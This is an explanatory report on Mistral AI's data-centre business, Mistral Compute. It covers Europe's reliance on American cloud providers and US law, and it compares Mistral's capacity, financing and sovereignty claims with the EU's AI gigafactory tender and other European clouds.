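# Mistral Compute and Europe's Dependence on American Cloud Companies

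## What is Mistral Compute, and what dependence is it meant to reduce?

Mistral Compute is the data-centre and cloud business of Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Three French researchers, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral in April 2023, and the company announced Mistral Compute in June 2025. The business buys AI chips, installs them in European data centres and rents out the capacity to customers who would otherwise mostly rent from American firms. By mid-2026 one large site south of Paris was running, but most of the rest of the plan had not yet been carried out.

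Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. People measure it in chips, megawatts of power or arithmetic operations, and a fair amount of the confusion about Mistral's plans comes from switching between chips and megawatts. An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations; most of those in use are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Compute sovereignty is, roughly, a state or region's ability to secure and control the compute it relies on, but authors differ on how much control that takes. For example, a data centre can be in France and belong to a French company but still be full of American chips.

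### Market share and American law

The market-research firm Synergy Research Group estimated in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 70% of the European cloud market. European providers held about 15%, roughly half their share in 2017. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that Europe imports 80% of its digital services from hyperscalers, according to the official record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). Synergy's estimate is safer to use, because Mensch cited no source, his company sells an alternative to the hyperscalers, and "digital services" is a wider category than cloud.

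Buying from foreign suppliers can become a problem when their government makes demands. Europeans worry that the US government could obtain their data or cut off their service. The worry about data access focuses on the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law.

Suppose a French company keeps its files with an American cloud provider, in a data centre in Frankfurt, and US prosecutors want them. The prosecutors start in an American court, under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which the CLOUD Act amended. For the contents of files or messages they generally need a warrant, so a judge must find probable cause. For records about the account a lower standard is enough, and for basic subscriber details a subpoena will do. They serve the order on the provider, and no French or German court takes part. The provider must then produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", and since 2018 the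 location of the data has made no difference. (Microsoft had fought a warrant for emails on a server in Ireland as far as the Supreme Court. Congress changed the law before the justices ruled.)

The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the order. The Act specifically allows this when the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has signed an executive agreement with Washington. Britain and Australia signed the first of these agreements, and the EU opened talks on one in 2019. Where no agreement exists, the provider can still ask the judge to weigh the conflict with foreign law under older principles of comity, but that is much less certain to work. If the provider loses, it must hand over the files, and the judge can forbid it to tell the customer. But under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection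 law, a foreign court's order has no force unless it rests on an international agreement, so the provider may have to break one law to obey the other.

The Act does not require a provider to decrypt data, so if only the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider has no readable data to hand over. This protects stored files better than AI work, because a GPU normally has to process data in readable form.

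American jurisdiction also extends beyond American-owned companies. A European company with enough business in the United States can fall under it, and Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral earns about a quarter of its revenue outside Europe and exports to the United States. Moving from Microsoft to Mistral therefore removes the clearest source of exposure, an American parent company, but doesn't guarantee immunity. At the same hearing, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's director of public affairs, proposed that a sovereign cloud should have no foreign controlling owner and that its data should never come under American jurisdiction. It is not clear that Mistral meets the second condition for every customer.

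The fear that the United States could switch off a service concerns instruments such as sanctions and export controls. The CLOUD Act gives nobody that power. Mensch told the inquiry that essential services need AI access that nobody can cut, and that the question was not theoretical, though he named no case. The inquiry's rapporteur wants a panel of economists to estimate the effect of a general American "kill switch", according to *Dépendances numériques*, Theatrum Belli's summary of the inquiry's final report.

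### The case in Mistral's words

In its launch post of 11 June 2025, *Mistral Compute* (2025), Mistral AI argued that ownership of AI infrastructure "should not be restricted to two or three powerful companies". It had found GPUs expensive and scarce when training its own models, had built a platform to cope, and was now opening that platform to others. It offered the platform both to countries and industries "waiting for an alternative to US or China-based cloud and AI providers" and to American and Chinese companies that wanted to serve Europeans from within the region.

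Eleven months later, the tone had hardened. On 12 May 2026, Mensch gave sworn evidence and answered questions before the National Assembly, an appearance sometimes mistakenly described as a speech. In his closing remarks, he said France and Europe should combine their strength in AI with their electricity and win back market share. Otherwise, he said in a now famous line, "nous allons devenir un État vassal" (we are going to become a vassal state).

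His reasons were mostly about money. Mistral spends the equivalent of 10% of its wage bill on AI. He argued that if all of Europe did the same within three or four years, it would be buying about €1 trillion of AI services, and that buying them from abroad would widen the trade deficit and fund research elsewhere. Electricity makes up only about a tenth of the cost of producing AI output, so if Europe only supplied power to foreign companies' data centres, 90% of the value would go abroad. The totals are shaky. Later in the hearing he put the European market at €8 trillion a year, but the figures he gave for it, 400 million people at €10,000 each, multiply to €4 trillion. It is also a bold assumption that hospitals and bakeries would spend as large a share on AI as an AI company does. His point about where the margin goes would still hold if the totals were much smaller.

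Mensch said Europe obviously could not compete without depending on outside suppliers ("Évidemment non"). He treats sovereignty as bargaining power, which a region gains by producing some of its own digital services and exporting some.

### From bare servers to managed services

At the most basic level, customers rent bare metal, meaning whole physical servers on which they install whatever software they choose. The next level adds orchestration, the software that spreads a job across many GPUs and keeps it running. The top level is a fully managed platform, where customers send requests to a model through a programming interface without managing servers. The launch offer also included Mistral's training suite, for customers who want models for a particular region or field, such as defence or drug discovery. Mistral AI's current product page lists monitoring of each GPU's health, access controls,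 guaranteed service levels and encryption with customer-supplied keys.

Mistral AI widened its range of services in August 2026, announcing in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* that customers could choose whether their inference (the running of a finished model) takes place in Europe or the United States. It allowed for limited transfers to subcontractors outside the chosen region. It also began to host other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral can host this model and still offer an alternative to Chinese providers, because it can run an open model on its own machines without sending anything to the developer. The model still has any biases it acquired in training, a form of dependence that Mensch had complained about in May.

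Ten launch partners lent their names in 2025:

- the AI developers Black Forest Labs and Kyutai
- the bank BNP Paribas
- the e-commerce software company Mirakl
- the telecoms operator Orange
- the industrial and energy companies Schneider Electric and SLB
- the railway SNCF
- the defence group Thales
- the utility Veolia

Mistral thanked them for their support but announced no orders. In August 2026 it acknowledged that most of its customers were still running its models in their own data centres and cloud environments.

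### What exists, what has money behind it, and what is a target

The main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, in the Essonne department south of Paris. In March 2025, Fluidstack and Eclairion agreed to deliver a 40 MW cluster there for Mistral within the year, according to insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025). Fluidstack is an AI cloud company founded in London, and Eclairion is a French builder of modular data centres. The cluster came slightly late. In May 2026, Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, described it as a working 40 MW facility that had been training models since early that year, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI*. Mensch testified the same month that Mistral was training its new generation of models in France, on what he called the country's largest computing cluster.

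Fluidstack appears to have left the Mistral project. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that the company had withdrawn from it and from a planned one-gigawatt site at Bosquel in northern France to concentrate on the United States. The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026) repeats both claims. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026), which draws on the same Bloomberg story, describes them more loosely as a revision of Fluidstack's French plans. All of this rests on one news report, but the exit did not stop the cluster from operating.

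On 30 March 2026 Mistral announced a loan of $830 million (€722 million) from seven lenders: Bpifrance (the French public investment bank), BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and Japan's MUFG. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the lenders, describes it as Europe's first limited-recourse financing of GPUs, meaning that the lenders rely mainly on the project's own assets and income for repayment and have only a limited claim on the rest of the borrower. The loan covers 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel and brings Mistral's powered capacity to 44 MW. Linklaters expected operation in the second quarter of 2026, while SiliconANGLE's *LLM developer Mistral AI raises $830M in debt financing* (2026) gave the second half of the year. In June NVIDIA still described the 44 MW data centre as under construction.

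The drop from 2025's 18,000 chips to 13,800 is probably not a cut. NVIDIA originally described the 18,000 as a mix of Blackwell chips and the newer Blackwell Ultra generation, and The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* placed them in the Essonne data centre. The GB300 belongs to the newer generation. On the simplest reading, the loan paid for the newer chips in the original order, and the remaining 4,200 or so are older ones.

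The power supply fits that reading. Mensch's rule of thumb is 2 kilowatts per GPU, so 18,000 GPUs would need 36 MW, well within the 44 MW supply. Adding 13,800 GPUs to an existing 18,000 would take about 64 MW. SiliconANGLE counts each GB300 as a unit with two GPUs, but that would double the order to 27,600 GPUs and require 55 MW. Nvidia's statement in June 2026 that Mistral's first deployment was "already operational with 18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems" conflicts with this reading. It would make all 18,000 the older type and leave power for only about 4,000 new ones. Laurent noted that Mistral did not specify what share of the 44 MW the GB300s would take. The reading is therefore an inference, and it implies that the cluster began operating in early 2026 well below its full size.

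Mistral's next site is a 10 MW inference facility at Les Ulis, also in Essonne, which it announced in late May in *AI Now Summit 2026* (Mistral AI, 2026) and planned to open in the third quarter. Days later, *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe* (Alsop, 2026) reported that Digital Realty, an American data-centre landlord, would host a 10 MW Mistral cluster on its Paris South campus. The matching size, timing and side of Paris suggest that these are the same facility. If so, the "direct control over capacity" that Mistral advertised for Les Ulis means control of machines housed in an American company's building.

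Mistral's Swedish data centres are further off. The company said in February 2026 that it would invest €1.2 billion in them, its first outside France. AFP mentions the plan in *Microsoft Bets Big on AI, Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Pact With Mistral* (2026), a Deccan Chronicle report on Microsoft's agreement to rent some of Mistral's European capacity. VentureBeat places the site at Borlänge, with development running through 2027. The European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, is considering about €1 billion towards a €3 billion Mistral project in France and Sweden, but its July project page, *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026), lists the loan as still under appraisal.

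Mistral aims to have 200 MW of capacity by the end of 2027. Mensch told the inquiry about a 25 MW cluster in Sweden and an 80 MW project in France for 2027. Together with the sites at Bruyères-le-Châtel and Les Ulis, these add up to 159 MW, so about a fifth of the target has no identified site.

Mensch gave 2029 under oath as the date for the larger target, one gigawatt. By the end of that month the date was 2030, as part of a €4 billion programme, according to w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026), and in August Mistral wrote "up to" one gigawatt. Mensch estimates that a gigawatt costs $50 billion over five years. At that rate, €4 billion would pay for less than a tenth of the gigawatt, and less than half of the 200 MW target. Even with the €3 billion funding round of September 2026, most of the gigawatt would remain unfunded.

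### European Compute Units

Mensch had told the inquiry that Mistral was held back by not knowing who would buy its output in the years ahead. A company that knows this can raise debt and build faster than its rivals. The European Compute Unit (ECU), which Mistral introduced on 11 August 2026, is a contract meant to give Mistral that information. Customers commit to spending over several years, and Mistral uses the combined total to help decide how much capacity to build and where. Once the capacity is running, customers can use it through any Mistral Compute product and switch between products as their needs change.

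Stanciuc (2026) calls this a forward sale in *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. Customers sign for about five years with no early exit, terms she attributes to an interview Lacroix gave to *European Business Magazine*. Mistral can borrow against these commitments, and the buyers take the risk that the data centres are built late or not at all.

The five companies in the anchor group are ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines; Amadeus, the Spanish travel-technology company; Capgemini, the French IT-services group; CMA CGM, the shipping company; and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. None of them was among the ten launch partners of 2025.

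Stanciuc objects that ASML is both an investor in Mistral and a customer. It led Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round in September 2025, so its order is weaker evidence of demand on the open market than an order from an unconnected company would be. She adds that another of the five customers, Caisse des Dépôts, is in effect the French state. Her objection can be taken further, because at least three of the five already had ties to Mistral. Mensch had named Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM as customers in May, and ASML was by then using Mistral's tools in its engineering work.

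Mensch had in effect already answered the point about the state when he told the inquiry that European governments should concentrate their purchasing on AI and let the revenue fund research at home, as he said the United States has done since the 1940s. On that view, the state is meant to be an anchor customer. Mensch put public orders at about 20% of Mistral's software revenue.

That does not help with ASML. The better defence there is that lenders care whether a customer has to pay and is able to, and a five-year contract with ASML does well on both counts. The ECUs are decent evidence that Mistral can borrow for its next sites, but much weaker evidence that European companies with no previous connection to Mistral want to leave the hyperscalers.

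## How does it compare with the EU's gigafactories and other European clouds?

On 30 July 2026, twelve days before Mistral introduced its ECUs, the EU opened a tender for data centres it calls AI gigafactories. The tender is based on much the same idea as the ECUs. Public bodies promise to buy computing time before the data centres exist, and private companies use that promise to help raise the money to build them. Each gigafactory would be larger than Mistral's current site, though by less than the published chip counts suggest.

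### From InvestAI to the tender

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced the EU's gigafactory plan at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It was part of InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* reports that five sites were planned at that stage.

The Commission then asked who might be interested in building a gigafactory. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, a response von der Leyen called "overwhelming". But these were not binding, and companies submitted them before they knew the terms.

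EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers, could not support commercial sites of this kind until Council Regulation 2026/150 widened its mandate in January 2026. The regulation allowed public bodies either to pay part of the cost of the computing equipment or to guarantee that they would buy an equivalent amount of computing time, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) by the digital-policy think tank Open Future. EuroHPC chose the purchase guarantee, so the public will not own the sites.

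Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The target is up to €10 billion of public money, split equally between the EU and member states. The Commission hopes this will attract another €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion of the EU's half is firm, as Open Future pointed out in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which member states have not yet agreed on.

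### How the purchase guarantee works

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the programme into two lots.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum accelerators in phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum accelerators in phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| Firm EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million |
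| Possible further EU money per site | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

For a large EU gigafactory, the winning consortium signs a framework contract and has up to 18 months to install at least 40,000 accelerators. It raises the money itself. Once the site passes a technical audit, the EU pays up to €200 million over five years for computing time, and one or more member states must at least match that. If the next EU budget provides the funds, the public buyers sign further contracts, and the consortium has 12 months to reach 100,000 accelerators.

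The EU's payments may not exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, so a large site must spend about €1.2 billion on equipment to qualify for the full €200 million. Buildings and running costs don't count towards the €1.2 billion.

A large site can rely on about €400 million from the EU and member states together, or €80 million a year. That is perhaps a tenth of the cost of a full gigafactory, which EuroHPC estimates to be at least €4–5 billion. The guarantee helps, but a consortium still needs other large customers before a bank will seriously consider lending to it.

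The public buyers want more than bare servers. In the first contracts, at least half of their computing time goes to managed platforms for developing models, and the rest to ready-to-use AI services, including models that the operator already hosts. Mistral could therefore earn money by supplying models to a gigafactory, even if it has no part in building one.

The Commission has also signed letters of intent with three American chip designers, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to give the consortia "seamless access to necessary hardware". The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform calls the letters a follow-up to the EU–US trade deal. Consortia may buy from any supplier in Europe or "likeminded" countries and can reserve part of their orders for European start-ups. Most of the money will probably still go to the United States, since every accelerator in EuroHPC's list of performance scores is an American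 design, from Nvidia, AMD or Google.

### Who is bidding, and is Mistral among them?

In October the Commission moved the original deadline of 12 November 2026 to 3 December after no offers had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders on contracts this size tend to submit at the last moment. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. Lot 2 kept its 3 December deadline, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), and has now closed. EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027. With 18 months for installation, the first large sites should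 open in the second half of 2028, and the medium ones are likely to open later.

The known contenders are mostly national alliances. Spain's brings together the state technology agency SETT, Telefónica, the construction group ACS, Santander, the AI company Multiverse Computing and the Catalan government. It was far from ready in September, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). In Germany, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) named Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group behind Lidl, as competitors. Another German consortium, led by the builder Hochtief, has lost Vodafone and the hosting company Ionos. Seyfferth's *Vodafone und Ionos verlassen Hochtiefs KI-Konsortium* (2026) reported their exit the day after Lot 2 closed, citing the newspaper *Handelsblatt*.

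France has at least two gigafactory consortia, AION and AETHER. *Gigafactory IA in Europa* (Dosi, 2026) reported in June that AION wants a one-gigawatt site. AETHER was in advanced talks in July over two campuses near Strasbourg (ServerNews, *Консорциум ÆTHER готов взяться за реиндустриализацию и ИИ-возрождение Европы*, 2026). Its partners include the server maker 2CRSi and the chip designer SiPearl, and it plans to use chips from SiPearl and the Dutch company Axelera (ServerNews, *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl*, 2026). SiPearl makes general-purpose processors and Axelera makes inference chips, so AETHER would probably still need American accelerators to train large models.

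There is no firm evidence that Mistral belongs to either consortium, or to any other, and EuroHPC has published no list of bidders. Mistral might have good reasons to stay out. Its own plan for 200 MW by the end of 2027 would deliver capacity sooner than the tender will. A public governance body also oversees each gigafactory and must approve any substantial change in its ownership or finances, which could be awkward for a start-up that raises new capital every year. But a five-year contract with public buyers is the kind of commitment that Mensch told the National Assembly he wanted.

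French public money may also be limited. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* puts France's planned contribution at €100 million. That would equal the EU's first payments to one medium site but only half of its first payments to a large one, so a large French site would need more money from the French government or help from another member state.

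### Hyperscalers as customers

EuroHPC requires every gigafactory consortium to have a coordinator that Europeans effectively control. Its definition of control covers majority ownership, veto rights, and financial or commercial links. Staff inside the EU must operate the critical systems, and the site's own data must stay in the EU, out of reach of foreign law. These rules are close to the definition of a sovereign cloud that Mistral's Herblin-Stoop gave the French inquiry.

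The rules for customers are much looser. A hyperscaler can sign up as an anchor customer, meaning one that commits early to a large block of capacity, and then run that block itself and resell it. The services it sells from that block "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Bidders can also use contracts with such customers to show that their site is commercially viable.

Open Future's main objection is that the companies with enough demand to fill a gigafactory probably include those whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. It also says the EU is betting that European companies and researchers will need very large sites rather than smaller or more spread-out ones.

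The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, raised this problem five months before the tender opened. Its letter, *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler held a dominant position. It also asked for computing capacity to be reserved for European users, with exceptions only where they served European interests. The rule on coordinators largely grants the first request. EuroHPC did not grant the second, since the sites are open to customers worldwide.

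The Forum also correctly warned that countries that had already finished their 2026 budgets would struggle to commit money quickly. Eight months later, EuroHPC gave that reason for extending Lot 1. Some governments had hoped to use the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but they had to commit that money under contract by June 2026, and the tender didn't open until the end of July.

EuroHPC argues in its defence that a new site needs income from the day it opens, and that hyperscalers can provide it while European demand grows. Bidders must present a plan, with dates, for widening their customer base. They must also screen users across the whole site, including the hyperscalers' blocks. The public governance body must approve access for foreign entities that might threaten EU interests.

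Screening users is a reasonable answer to security concerns but a weaker one to concerns about market power. It can keep a hostile user out, but it doesn't stop Microsoft or Amazon from renting half a gigafactory and reselling the capacity to European companies under their own brands. How much that matters depends on how firmly EuroHPC holds operators to their diversification plans, which are still only a part of each bid that evaluators will score.

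Mistral has made the same trade without being required to. Its biggest announced contract is a multi-billion-dollar deal with Microsoft, which La Clé Publique considers more revealing than the €3 billion funding round that followed (*Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne*, 2026).

The think tank interface thinks the whole programme puts too much weight on supply. It argues that the Commission assumes a lack of compute is holding European AI back, when demand will decide whether the billions achieve anything. Deutsche Telekom's experience partly supports this. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that the company's AI data centre in Munich has sold out, but that its chief executive, Timotheus Höttges, has set conditions for joining a gigafactory bid because he thinks the tender promises too little use of the capacity. There is clearly European demand for a centre the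 size of Munich's, but nobody has shown that there is enough for seven sites several times as large.

The EU's other main instrument is the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission expects it to help triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. According to the Act's impact assessment, which Open Future cites, data-centre owners often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because contracts with them pay back the investment faster. More data centres in Europe could therefore mean more business for the hyperscalers, as the critics fear, unless the final law gives European customers a reason to choose other providers.

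### OVHcloud, Scaleway and Deutsche Telekom

Customers who want a European provider can already choose among several. OVHcloud, based in Roubaix, France, is a general cloud company that rents out GPUs alongside ordinary servers and storage. Scaleway, part of the French telecoms group iliad, does much the same on a smaller scale. The closest match to Mistral Compute is Deutsche Telekom's Industrial AI Cloud, which Telekom built with Nvidia in Munich for manufacturers and opened in early 2026.

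| | Mistral Compute | Deutsche Telekom, Munich | OVHcloud | Scaleway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Mistral AI, a private company whose shareholders include ASML | Listed company; the German state is the largest shareholder | Listed company; the Klaba family has a majority | iliad |
| Chips | 13,800 Nvidia GB300s on order or installed, plus older Blackwell chips | Up to 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs at launch, now doubling | Several generations of Nvidia GPUs; no public total | 1,016 Nvidia H100s in its 2023 cluster, with more since |
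| Power | 44 MW | 20 MW, the figure given with the expansion | No separate figure for AI | No separate figure for AI |
| Security certification | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | German C5 attestation for Telekom's public cloud | SecNumCloud for part of its range | French health-data certification; entered the SecNumCloud process in 2025 |
| Services | Bare servers, managed platform, its own and others' models | GPU rental, industrial simulation, AI platform | General cloud, GPU rental, access to open models | General cloud, GPU rental, access to open models |
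| Main customers | Mistral itself, Microsoft, the five ECU buyers | Industrial and robotics companies | Businesses, developers, public bodies | Start-ups and AI labs, including Kyutai |

The ISO 27001, SOC 2 and C5 certifications mainly cover how well a provider manages security. SecNumCloud, which the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI awards, also covers ownership and foreign law. A qualified provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% each and 39% altogether. For a French ministry worried about the CLOUD Act, the certification row is the most useful in the table, and OVHcloud has the advantage there.

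Telekom is expanding cheaply. Bernhard puts the cost of the second stage at just under €250 million, about a third of Mistral's loan. But when Nvidia announced the Munich project in November 2025, it described a mix of B200s, which are made for training and running large models, and RTX PRO servers, which are better suited to graphics and simulation. EuroHPC scores a B200 at 3.2 times an older H100 and the RTX chip at 0.68 times. Depending on the mix, 10,000 GPUs could be equivalent to between 6,800 and 32,000 H100s.

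Unlike the other three, which mainly rent out capacity, Mistral also makes models and is its own first customer. It can train on any GPUs that have no tenant, so it is less exposed to the demand problem that the gigafactories face. It can also sell access to its finished models, which usually brings better margins than renting out servers.

Selling cloud computing while also developing models has drawbacks for Mistral. A rival developer might hesitate to train its next model on a competitor's machines, though Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, was willing to be a launch partner. When capacity is short, Mistral has to choose between its customers' work and its own. If its models fall behind, it loses revenue from them while it still has data centres to pay for, whereas OVHcloud would host another company's models.

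### How big is Mistral's cluster?

The loan that Laurent reported in March pays for 13,800 chips. Set against the 75,000 accelerators of a medium gigafactory, that looks like 18%.

But EuroHPC's minimums are in H100-equivalents, a unit based on the Nvidia chip that came out in 2022, and newer chips count for more. EuroHPC gives each GB300 in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks a score of 4.55, so:

13,800 × 4.55 ≈ 62,800 H100-equivalents

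This is 84% of the minimum for a medium gigafactory, or 63% of the minimum for a large one. If the cluster also contains about 4,200 older GB200s, as the power supply suggests, then at a score of 3.44 each they add about 14,400 units. The total would then be about 77,000, slightly more than the minimum for a medium site. By the same arithmetic, a consortium could meet the 100,000 minimum for a large site with about 13,800 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips, nearly the same as the number of GB300s that Mistral ordered.

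The scores favor new hardware. EuroHPC calculates them from manufacturers' specifications, as a weighted average of a chip's speed at different levels of numerical precision, adjusted for memory bandwidth. Calculations with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, where recent chips have improved most, make up 60% of the weight. At 16 bits, which developers still use for much of their training, a GB300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. By that measure, the 13,800 chips amount to 46% of a medium gigafactory.

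The figure is lower still when measured by power, as Mistral's 44 MW is 37% of the 120 MW that a medium site needs in phase 2. That minimum looks high for the number of chips, and EuroHPC lets bidders argue for less, but a 120 MW site could grow well past 75,000 units. Depending on the measure, Mistral's first site is roughly between a third and four-fifths the size of a medium gigafactory, and it should be fully running about two years before the first gigafactory opens.

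Mistral's investment programme and the EU's gigafactories are both small compared with a hyperscaler's spending. Mistral plans to invest €4 billion by 2030, or about $4.6 billion at the exchange rate of its March loan. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) puts Microsoft's planned capital spending for 2026 at about $170 billion. At that rate, Microsoft spends as much as Mistral's whole programme in about ten days. All seven gigafactories, if the full €30 billion arrives, would cost about a fifth of Microsoft's planned spending for the year.

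## How independent is a European cloud built on Nvidia chips and foreign money?

Mistral Compute depends less on the United States than Amazon's or Microsoft's European data centres do, but more than the word "sovereign" suggests. A French company runs it, so far in France. But its chips are American, an Abu Dhabi state fund is a partner in the largest site it plans to use, and Microsoft is its largest announced customer. How much this matters depends on whether a customer fears losing the service, having a foreign government read its data, or finding that someone else has taken the capacity.

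### Territory, provider and chips

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) split compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They then mapped the cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centres, of nine providers that together hold about 70% of the world market. Of the 225 regions they found, 132 had AI accelerators.

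The EU has 27 of the 132 regions, compared with 26 in the United States and 22 in China, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. But European companies run only six of the 132, while American companies run 87 and Chinese companies 39, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Foreign companies must therefore run at least 21 of the EU's 27. The EU also supplies almost none of the chips. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, an infographic that draws on the study, puts American chipmakers' share of the world's AI accelerators above 95%.

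Mistral was not one of the nine providers in the census, but it would clearly count as European by territory and ownership and American by chips. The census is a limited measure of strength because it leaves out smaller providers and counts a region with a few hundred GPUs the same as one with tens of thousands.

The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025 to judge bids for its own cloud contracts, is more demanding. It scores providers on eight objectives and gives the most weight, 20%, to supply chains. The top assurance level allows no critical dependence on suppliers outside the EU. A cloud built on Nvidia chips could hardly reach that level, whoever owned it, though Mistral should score better on ownership, law and daily operations.

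The table below applies the same layered approach to Mistral Compute, with capital and customers added.

| Layer | Who could cut off the service? | Who could inspect it? | Who could redirect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | French authorities, the grid operator, a landlord | French courts and regulators | The French government, in an emergency |
| Operator | Mistral | Mistral, or a court with jurisdiction over it | Mistral |
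| Chips | Washington or Nvidia, but only for new chips, parts and updates | No known route to customers' data | Washington, by limiting whom the chips may serve |
| Capital | Lenders, after a default | Investors see accounts, not customers' data | Shareholders, slowly, through votes and funding |
| Customers | Microsoft, for services it resells | US courts, through Microsoft, for data it controls | Microsoft, within the capacity it rents |

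### Location and operator

Having the machines in France puts them within reach of French courts and EU regulators, but other governments can still claim authority over them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. The paper covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to late 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value, and for 56% among AI projects. The figures are rough because the paper uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and 36% of the value had no identifiable operator.

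Mistral mostly avoids this problem because US authorities would have to go through Mistral itself, relying on its American business. Its weak spot is its data-centre landlord. Richardson and colleagues count Equinix, an American company that rents out data-centre space, as an operator. By that standard, Mistral's planned Les Ulis facility would also have an American operator if it is in Digital Realty's building. An order against Digital Realty would yield little data, because a landlord can't normally read what is on a tenant's servers, but the company would still control the power, cooling and physical access.

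A month after Mensch warned the French inquiry about losing access to AI, a US order led to such a loss. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the company's Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter was secret and came without warning, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from all users, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts. Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to steps against misuse of Fable 5's cyber capabilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

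The law is unsettled on whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, but European customers lost access long before any court could decide. A French company running an open Mistral model on Mistral's machines would have been unaffected, which is the best evidence so far for Mistral's case. Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, made the point without naming Anthropic when he told Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that "there is politics involved in the access of these solutions".

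### Chips already installed and chips still to come

The US Commerce Department can send the same kind of letter to a chipmaker, as it did in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best data-centre chips to China without a licence. The Chips Joint Undertaking, the EU's partnership for semiconductor research and production, puts Europe's dependence on non-EU AI technology at about 100%.

If Mistral were cut off from Nvidia, the GPUs it has already installed could keep running. They don't need Nvidia's permission to operate, and Nvidia says that its chips contain no kill switch. But Mistral could lose access to replacement parts, technical support, new drivers and security fixes, so the cluster would become harder to maintain over months and fall behind its rivals over years. A cut-off would be a much greater threat to Mistral's growth plan, because more than three-quarters of its 200 MW target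 depends on chips that it has yet to install.

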